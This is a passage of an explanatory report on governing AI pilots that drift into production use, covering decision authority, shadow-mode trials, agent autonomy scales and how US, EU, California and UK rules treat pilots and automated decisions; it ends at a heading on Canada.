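# When an AI pilot must be governed as a production system: decision authority, review checkpoints and reclassification

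## What "pilot" and "production" mean, and what changes between them

An AI pilot is the use of an AI system on real work or real people, limited in scale and time, to learn whether to adopt it. Production is the use of a system as a normal part of an organisation's work, with no planned end. Organisations usually set lighter requirements for pilots than for production. They reason that a small, short trial can do only limited harm, and that few teams would try anything if they had to meet every requirement before learning whether a tool works.

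That reasoning holds while the trial stays small, short and tentative. But in some trials, staff come to rely on the system, the end date passes, and the output begins to determine what happens to people, while the trial is still called a pilot. This shift is hard to notice, partly because "pilot" and "production" are loosely defined.

### From proof of concept to production

The Digital Transformation Agency (2026), which advises the Australian government on digital investments, has released guidance for departments that want to turn AI experiments into working systems. *AI transition stages and dimensions* divides this path into three stages. A proof of concept is an early, experimental build that tests whether an idea is feasible. A pilot puts the system into real use on a limited scale, with a fixed budget and timeframe, to find out whether it is valuable, usable and ready. Production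 is the fully deployed system, built into ordinary operations.

The example throughout is a generative AI tool for a department's policy staff. At the proof-of-concept stage, the department builds the tool and tries it on historical case files to see whether it can summarise long policy documents, pick out the relevant points and support staff in their decisions. In the pilot, a small group of policy officers in one division use it on real, partly redacted documents and report on its accuracy and usability. In production, the whole department can use it. The tool connects to the secure document stores, the IT staff support it, and the government's assurance framework and service standard apply.

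More changes along the way than the number of users:

| | Proof of concept | Pilot | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Internal teams or a test group | Real staff or citizens in a limited setting | Everyone the system is meant for |
| Data | Synthetic, because of privacy risk | Live or near-live, with safeguards | Full live data |
| Links to other systems | Few or simulated | Partial and controlled | Full |
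| Oversight | Light, with some exemptions | Increased | Full compliance, audit and incident management |
| Tolerance of failure | High | Moderate | Low |
| Expected life | Short | Transitional | Long-term |

The boundaries between the stages are imprecise. No set number of users or months marks the end of a pilot, and the agency's own example of a proof of concept uses historical case files, although the table calls for synthetic data. Security requirements, the assurance framework and ordinary law apply at all three stages, but the amount of oversight increases from one stage to the next.

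Other schemes divide the path into different stages. The Government of Canada's *Roadmap to Scale AI Projects in the Public Sector* (2026) has five. Australian departments must keep an internal register of AI uses, with a field for the stage of each one. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability* gives three choices for that field: Discover, Operate and Retire. Whoever registers a pilot has to decide whether it belongs under Discover or Operate.

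The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, collects a yearly inventory of federal AI uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) sorts them into pre-deployment, pilot, deployed and retired. Its definition of a pilot is almost circular, as a use deployed "in a limited test or pilot capacity". A use counts as operational if a department actively authorises it or uses it to support its functions or mission, which also describes a pilot on real casework. These unclear definitions matter because each reported use needed a stage, and the government reported about 3,600 for 2025, according to the news outlet FedScoop.

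### Two senses of "production"

In software engineering, "production" means the live environment, with real users and real data. Engineers usually test a release first in a staging environment, which is a copy of production. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 34*, part of the Australian technical standard for AI, asks departments to match staging to production in configuration, libraries and dependencies, so that a system that behaves well in staging will also behave well in production.

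A system can be live in this sense and still reach very few people. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 35* requires departments to release AI systems into production in phases. They might send only part of the traffic to the new version, or start with a subset of users, so that they can find problems before everyone has the new system.

Managers, auditors and regulators tend to use "production" to describe a system's status. In this governance sense, a system is in production when the organisation has accepted it as part of normal work and the full duties apply to it.

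An AI system can be connected to an organisation's existing systems during a pilot, before it is approved for production. In the Digital Transformation Agency's *Scenario 2*, an illustrative case, a department builds a system that classifies incoming correspondence. Before development begins, the team and business leaders agree to measure success by processing time, accuracy and staff workload. The proof of concept beats its targets and leadership approves a pilot. During the pilot, the team develops the technology further, validates it, connects it to the department's existing systems and works out how staff will monitor it. Approval for production comes only after the system has met the requirements on results, risk controls and governance.

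So the connection to the department's working systems came before the approval. If live letters flowed through that connection, the classifier was in production in the technical sense but still a pilot in the governance sense. An engineer could report that it had been in production for months while a compliance officer called it a pilot, and both would be right. The technical sense is the one that counts for the person who wrote a letter, because the classifier affected whether that letter reached a desk.

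The opposite mismatch occurs when an organisation treats a system as finished and relies on it daily, but nobody has taken on the duties. INFORMS's *AI That Actually Ships* (2026), a playbook from a professional society for operations research, calls this "an unmanaged experiment wearing production clothes". Its remedy is a gate before each move, from prototype to pilot and from pilot to production. To pass, a team must show measured value with real users, evidence of usage, an approved route for the data, a named owner, a rehearsed way to roll the system back, and a completed risk review. Read literally, this puts several production duties on a pilot from its first day, which is stricter than the Australian scheme. However, the playbook is inconsistent on this, because its description of the stages mentions the owner and the rollback rehearsal only under production.

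### The full set of duties

Production-grade governance is the full set of duties for a system in normal use. There are seven:

- a named owner, so that an identifiable person answers for the system;
- testing before use, so that faults turn up in test cases and not in someone's claim or diagnosis;
- an impact assessment, so that the organisation works out in advance whom the system could harm and whether the benefit justifies the risk;
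- monitoring, so that staff notice when the system, its data or the way people use it has changed since the tests;
- appeal, so that a person on the wrong end of a decision can get a human to look at it again;
- incident response, so that people know where to report harm and someone with authority sees to the repair;
- a way to switch the system off, so that a fault does not go on doing damage after its discovery.

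Governments distinguish pilots from production systems in different ways. Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum from OMB's director to US federal departments, set minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. The practices include testing, impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight with a fail-safe, appeal, operator training, and a channel for public feedback. The memorandum exempts pilots that meet certain conditions.

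Australia's rules are more explicit about ownership and incidents. Version 2.0 of the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025), which took effect on 15 December 2025, requires each AI use within its scope to have an accountable owner, who registers it, carries out the impact assessment and monitors the system. The agency's *Preparedness and operations* requires departments to give staff and the public ways to report safety concerns, and requires a senior executive or governing body to oversee the response to an incident. On switching systems off, the agency's *Statement 36* recommends that departments define in advance how they will roll a system out and how they will roll it back.

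These requirements take substantial work, which is why people want to exempt pilots from them. An impact assessment under Vought's memorandum must cover the purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and a schedule for reassessment. A reviewer who was not involved in development must comment on the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it. For a six-week trial with ten users, this process could take longer than the trial.

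Australian departments must finish the assessment and deal with the risks it identifies before they deploy, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment*. After deployment, they must recheck the assessment whenever the system's scope, usage or operation changes materially, and review high-risk uses at least every 12 months. An organisation that discovers late that its pilot was really production has therefore missed the time when some of these duties would have been most useful.

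### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, which medical researchers also call a silent trial, the system has no authority. It runs on live cases and the organisation records its output, but nobody acts on it. *STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026) defines a silent trial by three features. The AI system does not change during the trial. It works on new cases as they arrive, in the setting where the hospital intends to use it. Clinicians cannot see its predictions, so the predictions cannot influence care.

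Their own software for silent trials searches a hospital's records at set intervals for eligible cases, sends the tissue slides to the model, stores each result, and logs what ran and what failed. Three institutions used it to test a model that predicts a gene mutation from images of stained tissue. Unlike a test on old data, a silent trial can show whether the right cases turn up in time, whether the slides are available, and whether the answer arrives soon enough to be useful.

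Before going live with software that detects up to 124 kinds of abnormality on chest X-rays, seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester used shadow mode to choose which abnormalities should move a patient up the queue for a radiologist's report. Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, ran the software without changing anyone's place in the queue. They tested it on 13,802 consecutive X-rays requested by general practitioners, and separately on 1,282 older X-rays from patients with confirmed lung cancer. A list of 18 abnormalities would have moved up 10.8% of the referred patients but missed 118 of the 1,282 cancers. A list of 41 would have missed only 35 cancers but moved up 37.9% of patients, which would have undermined the purpose of prioritising them. The clinicians chose a list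 of 32, which would have missed 53 cancers and moved up 21.6% of patients.

Some duties still apply in shadow mode. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, written with US rules in mind, expects an ethics board to review a shadow-mode trial, usually by a faster route, and requires checks for bias across patient groups. The Manchester trusts treated their trial as a service evaluation, which needed no formal ethical approval.

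More seriously, a trial that hides the output cannot show what people would do with it. According to *High Time for Pathology AI*, silent use can suggest that a tool would save pathologists time but cannot directly establish it. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such evaluations published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported technical measures of accuracy, and there was much less on how people and the system would work together. An organisation has to show staff the output to learn whether they will question it, ignore it or simply follow it, and from then on the system can gain authority even if nobody meant to grant it.

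### A pilot in name

In an invented example, a benefits office tries out a tool that sorts incoming claims into "straightforward" and "needs investigation". The trial is planned to last three months and cover one team and 500 claims. At first the caseworkers read every file and note whether they agree with the tool, which they nearly always do. Then a backlog builds up. By the fifth month they approve the straightforward claims from a list and open only the files marked for investigation. By the eighth month two more teams have joined, and claims marked for investigation wait six weeks longer than the rest, often without anyone having asked why the tool marked them.

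The software has not changed. Every approval still carries a caseworker's name, and the office's records still describe the tool as a pilot, so it has no impact assessment and no appeal route of its own. A claimant who has waited the extra six weeks cannot know that a trial caused the delay. If the office had run the tool in shadow mode, it would have produced the same list without moving any claims.

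What the office should do depends on three questions. When did the tool's sorting become a decision about people's claims, given that a human approved each one? Who should have been checking for that, and when? Once someone finds that it did, should the office take on the full duties, give the tool a smaller role, or end the trial?

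## When an AI output counts as a decision

A system has decision authority to the degree that its output settles what happens in a case, whatever the formal role of the people around it. Although nobody at the invented benefits office gave the sorting tool power over claims, it gained decision authority when caseworkers stopped opening the files it had marked as straightforward and left the others in a queue.

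One way to gauge a tool's decision authority is to ask whether a different output would have changed the outcome of a case. For example, would a claimant have waited longer if the tool had put the claim in the other pile? A tool has full authority over a step if changing its output would always change the outcome, and none if it never would. Most systems fall in between, and one system can have a lot of authority over some cases and very little over others.

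A high rate of agreement between staff and the system does not prove that the system has authority. While the caseworkers still read every file, they may well have reached the same conclusions without the tool. By the fifth month, the agreement rate on straightforward claims would have been about the same, even though the caseworkers had not formed their own view of the files they had not opened.

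Delegation, or giving a system authority over a class of cases, can happen by explicit choice or by habit. When the US Congress delegates power to a government agency, it must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) suggests similar limits for AI systems that take on governance work. The benefits office set no such limits because it did not know it had delegated any authority.

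### Capability, permission and autonomy

Decision authority is different from capability, permission and autonomy, though people often confuse them. Capability is what a system can do, permission is what the organisation's technical controls let it do, and autonomy is how long it acts without a person. The benefits tool is low on all three, since it can only sort claims into two piles, can only write a label in one field, and stops after each claim. Yet it determines how long people wait for money. A coding agent could work alone all night on a difficult program and still have little decision authority, because an engineer checks every line in the morning and rewrites half of them.

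Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, set out a scheme for rating AI agents at the oil company ExxonMobil, where they work. An agent here is software that plans and takes actions towards a goal. The scheme has one scale for capability and another for the autonomy that the company allows:

| Level | Capability (C) | Allowed autonomy (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Returns a result when called | A person does the task and calls the agent for single steps |
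| 2 | Reasons well enough to advise | The agent advises and people carry out every action |
| 3 | Plans and uses tools to finish a task that a person has defined | The agent acts under supervision, and people approve its actions or have a way to reverse or limit them |
| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | People set goals and limits in advance but do not approve each step |
| 5 | Runs a whole operation, monitors itself and adapts | People set policies and the agent makes decisions within them |

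Reviewers rate capability first, which limits how much autonomy is allowed. They then look for an autonomy level at which the risk is acceptable. If even A1 is too risky, the team has to redesign the system.

One of the company's agents repairs gaps in a large store of drilling data. When a user asks it to "find and fix data gaps", a supervisor program sends the request to one sub-agent that locates the gap and another that reads the job logs to diagnose the cause. The supervisor then starts a repair job. Each sub-agent alone would rate only C3, but Zheng and colleagues rate the whole system C4 because together the parts turn a goal into a series of steps and carry them out.

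ExxonMobil nevertheless deploys it at A3. A repair that refills missing data can corrupt systems that depend on the data, or lower its quality without anyone noticing, so a human supervisor monitors the results and approves consequential actions. The company was comfortable with A3 because staff can check the output against independent data and reverse the repairs, and because each sub-agent reasons through only three or four steps. Limits on repeated loops and a permanent log add protection. The company could also run the same agent at A2, where the agent would recommend repairs and staff would run them. Moving between the two levels would not require rating the capability again.

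This separation is useful because it stops a team from arguing that an agent should act alone merely because it can. But the A scale combines permission with autonomy, and reviewers assign a level based on how people are supposed to work with the system, so the scale does not measure how much the output determines the decision in practice.

In the company's other example, a C3 system helps engineers interpret about 20,000 field reports a year. ExxonMobil restricts it to advice, at A2, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well. According to Zheng and colleagues, a failure at this level is a flawed recommendation that a human reviewer can catch, but the reviewer needs the time and knowledge to do so. If the engineers came to rely on the system's findings because there were too many reports to read, its advice could determine more outcomes than the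 data agent's repairs, which a supervisor can refuse or reverse.

### Five legal tests

Legal duties often depend on whether an output counts as a decision, or comes close enough to one. Five tests matter most here:

| Test | An output or system is covered when | Who has to apply it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US memorandum M-25-21 | The output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with legal, material, binding or significant effect | Federal departments | Issued April 2025 |
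| Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Automated processing alone produces a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, which can include a score that someone else "draws strongly" on | Organisations that handle personal data | Court ruling of December 2023 |
| Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act | It has a listed sensitive use, unless it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions | Companies that supply or use listed systems | Duties start on 2 December 2027 |
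| California's privacy regulations | A business uses the output to make a significant decision "without human involvement" | Businesses, but not government | In force, with compliance due by 1 January 2027 |
| Article 22A of the UK GDPR | A decision with legal or similarly significant effects has "no meaningful human involvement" | Organisations that handle personal data | In force, with guidance issued in draft |

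Vought's memorandum, M-25-21, does not define "principal basis", but it states that AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so a department cannot take a system out of the category by adding a reviewer. AI can also be part of a sensitive process without being high-impact if its output is not really a principal basis for the decision, as might be true of software that only turns paper loan forms into text. For some uses, including decisions on federal loans and benefits, the memorandum presumes that the AI is high-impact, and an official who concludes otherwise must notify the department's chief AI officer in writing.

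The leading ruling on Article 22 is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as *SCHUFA*, from the EU's highest court, the CJEU. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked what data it held about her, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its clients made the decisions.

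The CJEU held that the score itself is a decision when a lender draws strongly on it. It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ the explanation the law requires for automated decisions, and the bank could not have given one because banks generally do not have the information. Because such a score is a decision, producing it is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. It is less clear whether the ruling applies when the scoring tool and the loan officer are in the same organisation, because that organisation can explain both.

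The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if its intended purpose is on a list of sensitive uses, which includes hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it only does one of four limited things: performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects departures from past patterns of decisions without replacing human assessment, or prepares for an assessment. The exemption never applies to profiling, as Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* notes. Profiling means automated evaluation of personal characteristics such as reliability or economic situation.

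An amending regulation postponed the high-risk duties for listed uses by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027 (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). In May 2026, the European Commission published its non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, and it planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year (*Draft high-risk guidelines*, in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, 2026). Under the draft, systems whose joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person count as one system, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains. A company could not avoid the duties by splitting a scoring tool into several modules that each look harmless.

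California's test depends on the human reviewer. Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. If any of these conditions is missing, the business is using automated decision-making technology. The business must then notify people before using the technology, explain its use on request, and usually let them opt out or appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

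The UK test is similar. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, updated its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) in March 2026. Under *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (ICO, 2026), a trained person with authority should review each decision and take the relevant data into account. The review must come before the decision takes effect, and occasional spot checks are not enough. A system does not count as making a decision when it simply applies a rule that a person has set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts.

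### Four hard cases

A hypothetical fund lends people money to repair their homes after a flood. It has 400 applications and enough money for 60 loans, and an AI tool scores each applicant's ability to repay. So that every test applies, a federal department runs the fund in the US case and a private lender runs it in the California case. The answers below are interpretations of the texts, which do not address these exact cases.

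| How the fund uses the tool | M-25-21 | *SCHUFA* | AI Act | California | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its ranking fixes which files anyone opens | Covered for unopened files | Probably covered | High-risk | Covered for unopened files | Covered for unopened files |
| Its refusals take effect unless someone objects within a day | Covered | Covered if objections are rare | High-risk | Covered if nobody properly reviewed the file | Covered if nobody properly reviewed the file |
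| It can approve alone, but only people can refuse | Approvals covered | Approvals probably covered | High-risk | Approvals covered | Approvals covered |
| It drafts the reasons after a person has decided | Not covered | Not covered | Probably exempt | Not covered | Not covered |

Loan officers open files in ranked order and stop after 90, when the money runs out. The other 310 applicants get no loan because of their rank, and nobody has looked at anything else about them. Choosing where to stop does not seem to make these rejections the officers' decisions, because in California a reviewer has to consider more than the output, and in the UK there has to be a review for each person. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B*, a set of replies to public comments, supports this reading. Some commenters wanted an exemption for the search software that recruiters use to narrow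 a pool of applicants. The agency refused, replying that the rules would apply if a business used such software to make a significant decision without human involvement.

Vought's memorandum also recognises that risk can arise when AI "silently declines to take an action". The tool's ranking may not have counted as a decision for the 90 files that officers opened, because a careful officer might approve or refuse for reasons unrelated to the rank. A fund that examined only those files could therefore conclude that people were making all the decisions, and miss the 310 unopened files that the tool had decided.

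Describing the ranking as preparation for a human assessment would not help the fund under the AI Act, because scoring someone's ability to repay is profiling. The same is true of the next two cases. The question of material influence therefore doesn't arise for this tool, though it would for one that only checked whether applications were complete.

Suppose a tool recommends refusing an application, and the refusal letter goes out the next day unless an officer objects. The recommendation is clearly a principal basis for the refusal, and under M-25-21 the officer's chance to object does not change that. Under the *SCHUFA* test, the answer depends on how often officers object. If they object to one refusal in 200, the tool plays the "determining role" that the CJEU described, but the case for saying so is weaker if they object to one in three.

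In California and the UK, the fund needs to know whether the officer studied the file during the day. An officer who studied it and chose not to object was involved in the decision, while one who never opened it was not. Both cases leave the same record, since nobody objected. The ICO tells organisations to record how the person was involved, but a system that treats silence as consent does not do this unless someone adds a separate log. A right to complain afterwards does not count as involvement either. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's system sets credit limits and a human reviews the result only if the customer challenges it, and the ICO finds no meaningful human involvement.

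A system that can only approve loans can still make decisions that count, because most of the tests cover favourable decisions as well as refusals. California's definition includes the "provision or denial" of a loan, and the ICO's examples of legal effects include approving access to a public service. *SCHUFA* concerned a refusal, but Article 22 covers legal effects of any kind, and a loan contract has them. The rule is different for UK law enforcement bodies. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the part of the UK's Data Protection Act that applies to them, covers only decisions with adverse effects, so it would not cover a system that could only decide in a person's favour.

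Refusals are harder to classify. Applications that the tool does not approve go to an officer, who knows that the tool did not approve them. If officers then refuse nearly all of them, the tool's failure to approve has much the same effect as a refusal. It could then count as a decision under M-25-21 and *SCHUFA*, but it would not in California or the UK as long as the officers reviewed each file properly.

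When a loan officer refuses an application and an AI tool then writes the letter explaining why, none of the tests seems to cover the letter, because the officer had decided before the tool produced anything. The AI Act also has an exemption for improving work that a person has already finished. But if the same system had also scored the applicant, the scoring and the drafting would probably be assessed together under the EU's draft guidelines.

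The drafting can still do harm. An applicant who wants to appeal will argue against the reasons in the letter, which may not be the reasons the officer had. Caputo explains that US administrative law addresses this problem separately, by requiring agencies to give the true reasons for their actions and not make up plausible ones afterwards. Writing reasons can also work as a check, since an officer who struggles to justify a refusal may reconsider it. A tool that can write a fluent justification for any decision removes that check, so it can change outcomes without recommending one.

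### Why the tests disagree

The tests differ most when the human review is good. Suppose a trained officer reads every file, has enough time, can overrule the score, and agrees with it in 98 cases out of 100. In California and the UK, the officer's review keeps these decisions outside the rules on automated decisions. Under M-25-21, the score could still be a principal basis for the decisions, and under *SCHUFA* the score itself could count as a decision if the officer draws strongly on it.

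Under M-25-21 and *SCHUFA*, whether an AI output counts as a decision depends on how much it influences the outcome, while the California and UK tests depend on what the reviewer does. Influence is closer to decision authority, but it is difficult to establish because neither M-25-21 nor *SCHUFA* gives a percentage, and an organisation would have to work out what its officers would have done without the score. A reviewer's training, powers and working time are easier to check. The AI Act starts from the system's intended purpose, so a company can classify most tools before anyone has used them, but the classification may reveal little about how staff will treat the output.

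The legal consequences also differ. An output that counts as a decision under *SCHUFA* is prohibited unless an exception applies. In 2025 the UK replaced its version of that prohibition with what the ICO calls "a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*). M-25-21 mostly creates internal duties, such as testing and monitoring, which make sense even where a human reviews everything.

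The California Privacy Protection Agency deliberately narrowed its test. An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, but the agency changed this to "substantially replace". Critics objected that a business could avoid the rules with minimal human involvement, and that people tend to rely too much on automated systems. The agency replied in *FSOR Appendix B* that businesses cannot "self-certify" their way out of the rules, and that analysing an output includes devoting the necessary time and resources to it.

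That standard is demanding if a business follows it, but the business is the first to judge its own reviewers, and UK experience suggests that many organisations judge poorly. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. *AI and recruitment*, by the law firm Edwin Coe, reports that the ICO engaged with more than 30 employers and found many using AI hiring tools without recognising that the tools triggered legal duties.

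To find out whether its pilot is making decisions, an organisation therefore needs to examine how the tool influences outcomes, including in cases that no reviewer saw, and what its reviewers do. None of the five triggers depends on whether the organisation calls the system a pilot, although M-25-21 exempts some pilots from the resulting duties.

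## How rules exempt pilots, and where the exemption ends

The duties apply to any system that meets one of the five tests, including a pilot, unless a rule exempts it. Rule-makers grant such exemptions mainly because an organisation needs evidence from real use to show that a system works, but duties written for normal use can require much of that evidence before use begins. For example, M-25-21 requires an impact assessment to support the expected benefit with specific metrics or qualitative analysis, but a department that has never tried the tool on a live claim has little to measure.

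Some governments exempt pilots in exchange for commitments from the companies running them. *Authorized AI Pilots*, the Utah Department of Commerce's public record of the state's agreements with companies, lists the regulations Utah has set aside for each test, what the company promised, and whether the agreement is still in force. The federal exemption requires less in return.

### The four conditions in M-25-21

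Until 2025, US federal departments had no general exemption for pilots. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the memorandum that M-25-21 replaced, excused a department from the minimum practices when it was evaluating a product solely to decide whether to buy it, or when it was testing a system under controlled conditions to meet the requirements. A footnote barred departments from using the testing exclusion for AI in real-world conditions, unless the section specifically allowed it. The memorandum encouraged pilots as the last stage of testing, provided they had strong monitoring and safeguards.

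Vought's memorandum instead exempts "pilot programs for a proposed AI use case" from all the minimum practices for high-impact AI, on four conditions.

The pilot must be "of limited scale and duration". The memorandum doesn't define "pilot" or "limited", and it sets no maximum number of people, cases, offices or months. Both limits are necessary, so a ten-person trial with no planned end would seem to fail. The department judges borderline cases itself. If the invented benefits office were federal, its trial would have met this condition at the start, with one team, 500 claims and a three-month plan. By the eighth month it had three teams and had overrun by five months, but the memorandum doesn't specify when it stopped being limited.

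The department's chief AI officer must certify that the pilot may go forward, and the department must track the certification centrally. This is probably the most useful of the four conditions, because it gives an auditor a list to work from and an official to question. However, the memorandum does not require the officer to set an end date, write down the risks or review the pilot again.

It is much stricter about waivers, which are the other way to avoid a minimum practice. To waive a practice, the chief AI officer must write a determination, based on a risk assessment of that system, showing that compliance would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year, and reassess it if conditions change significantly. The department must also normally publish a summary. None of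 these requirements applies to a pilot certification, even though the pilot exemption lifts every minimum practice and a waiver may lift only one. A department that cannot meet one requirement therefore has a reason to call its system a pilot.

The third condition is that people who may interact with the AI must, "when possible", be able to opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed decision. It is unclear who this covers. At the benefits office, the caseworkers interact with the sorting tool, and if only they count, the office could meet the condition without telling claimants that the tool exists. A broader reading would include anyone whose claim the tool sorts, which fits the purpose of the condition better but stretches the word "interact".

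Finally, the department must apply the minimum practices "where practicable", which narrows the exemption. A six-week trial may have no time for an independent review of an impact assessment, but the team can usually monitor errors, train the staff who use the tool, and have a person review disputed results. The benefits office could easily have offered claimants a human review, since caseworkers were already handling the claims. The memorandum does not say who decides what is practicable, or require the department to record its reasons.

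### What happens when the period ends

M-25-21 has no rule for the end of a pilot, such as a default that the system stops or the full duties apply on a certain date.

The text supports an argument that the exemption can lapse. The exemption covers a "proposed" use, and a use that a department already depends on for its ordinary work is hard to describe as proposed. The exemption also applies only while the four conditions hold. Once a high-impact pilot stops being limited, the minimum practices apply to it, and the department must safely discontinue it if it does not comply. Departments had until 3 April 2026 to put the practices in place for existing uses, so a pilot that lost its exemption today would have no grace period.

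Someone has to notice when a pilot no longer qualifies for its exemption. The memorandum requires departments to reassess an impact assessment after a significant modification, which it defines to include a significant change in context, scope or intended purpose. That requirement would cover a tool that spread from one team to three, but an exempt pilot may have no impact assessment to reassess.

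A department can fill this gap with its own rules. The US Office of Personnel Management's *AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) describes five phases: sandbox, development, pilot, production and decommissioning. Each has entry and exit criteria. A board chaired by the director approves moves between phases, reviews the inventory of AI uses every quarter, and can suspend a non-compliant system's authority to operate. The plan sets no maximum size or length for a pilot, but the quarterly review should bring an overdue pilot before senior officials within about three months. Whether they act then depends on their asking when the pilot was supposed to end.

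### Pilots in the federal inventory

The annual inventory of federal AI uses might be expected to reveal overdue pilots. OMB's reporting guidance defines four stages, and AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts the entries in each from the government's own data file:

| Stage | Definition in the guidance | Uses reported for 2025 | Share of all 3,611 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | In development or acquisition | 1,479 | 41% |
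| Pilot | Deployed in a limited test or pilot capacity | 440 | 12% |
| Deployed | Actively authorised or used to support the department's functions or mission | 1,040 | 29% |
| Retired | In the previous year's inventory, but since discontinued | 314 | 9% |

The four figures total 3,273, which leaves 338 entries, or 9%, without any of these labels. This explains some differences between published totals. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports 1,818 uses as deployed or piloted, but only 1,480 entries carry either label. The higher figure includes the 338 unlabelled entries because it is the total minus the pre-deployment and retired entries. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) leaves out the unlabelled entries and finds that nearly 60% of the rest are pilots or in pre-deployment.

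These figures don't show how many pilots have outlasted their purpose. The form has a field for a pilot's start date, but none for its planned end date or the chief AI officer's certification. For more on pilots, the guidance mistakenly cites the paragraph of M-25-21 on waivers, when the exemption is in the paragraph before it.

The pilot label also reduces what a department has to disclose. Departments must answer the questions about the minimum practices only for high-impact uses that are fully deployed, so they can leave all of those questions blank for a high-impact pilot.

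AI Analytics found that, for each safeguard, agencies gave no answer for about 71% of the 445 high-impact uses. Some of those uses may be pilots or still in development, in which case agencies did not have to answer. Brookings' figure is more telling because it covers only deployed high-impact uses, for which agencies did have to answer. More than 85% of those lacked some of the required information. Agencies may have had safeguards that they failed to report, but the inventory is a poor way for outsiders to check whether a system has moved from lighter requirements to full ones. Several agencies also changed their entries around the April 2026 deadline, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, so counts from different months may not match.

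### A fixed time limit in the EU

The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a system reaches the market or enters service. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that this exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Such testing has its own rules, which are far more specific than the American ones.

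Under *Article 60* of the EU AI Act, a company that wants to test a high-risk system on real cases must write a plan covering the test's objectives, methods, location, participants, duration and monitoring. The company must submit the plan to the national market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces product rules. According to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.60*, a compliance summary, the company may treat the plan as approved if the authority does not reply within 30 days, unless national law requires express permission. The company must also register the test and obtain an identification number for it.

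The test may last only as long as it needs to, up to six months. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60*, the company can extend it by up to six more months if it notifies the authority first. Article 61 requires participants' informed consent and lets them withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Law enforcement tests are exempt from the consent requirement if asking for consent would prevent the test, but the test must then have no negative effect on the people involved.

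Another condition is that the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's outputs. The benefits office's sorting tool would probably not meet this condition, because a caseworker can remove a mark from a file but cannot undo the six weeks someone has already waited.

Unlike M-25-21, the Act's definition of real-world testing sets a default for tests that run past their time limit. A test does not count as putting a system into service if it meets all the conditions. If the company continues after the time limit, the test no longer meets them, and the system is in service, with whatever duties apply at that point.

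The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, kept the time limit but widened the range of systems that companies can test. Article 60, which had covered the Act's list of sensitive uses, now also covers AI in products under some EU safety laws, including medical devices and toys. The new *Article 60a* of the EU AI Act lets member states set up their own testing frameworks for another group of products, including cars and aircraft. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), and the extended rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

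Until the high-risk duties for listed uses begin in December 2027, a company that declares a test seems to face more requirements under the AI Act than one that simply deploys the same system, although data protection law applies to both. The testing rules will give companies an advantage only once those duties apply.

A short limit can also end a test before the best evidence arrives. To find out how often its tool led to wrong refusals, the benefits office might have to wait for claimants to appeal and tribunals to rule. That could easily take more than a year, which is longer than an EU test can last.

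### Canada: duties from the first real decision

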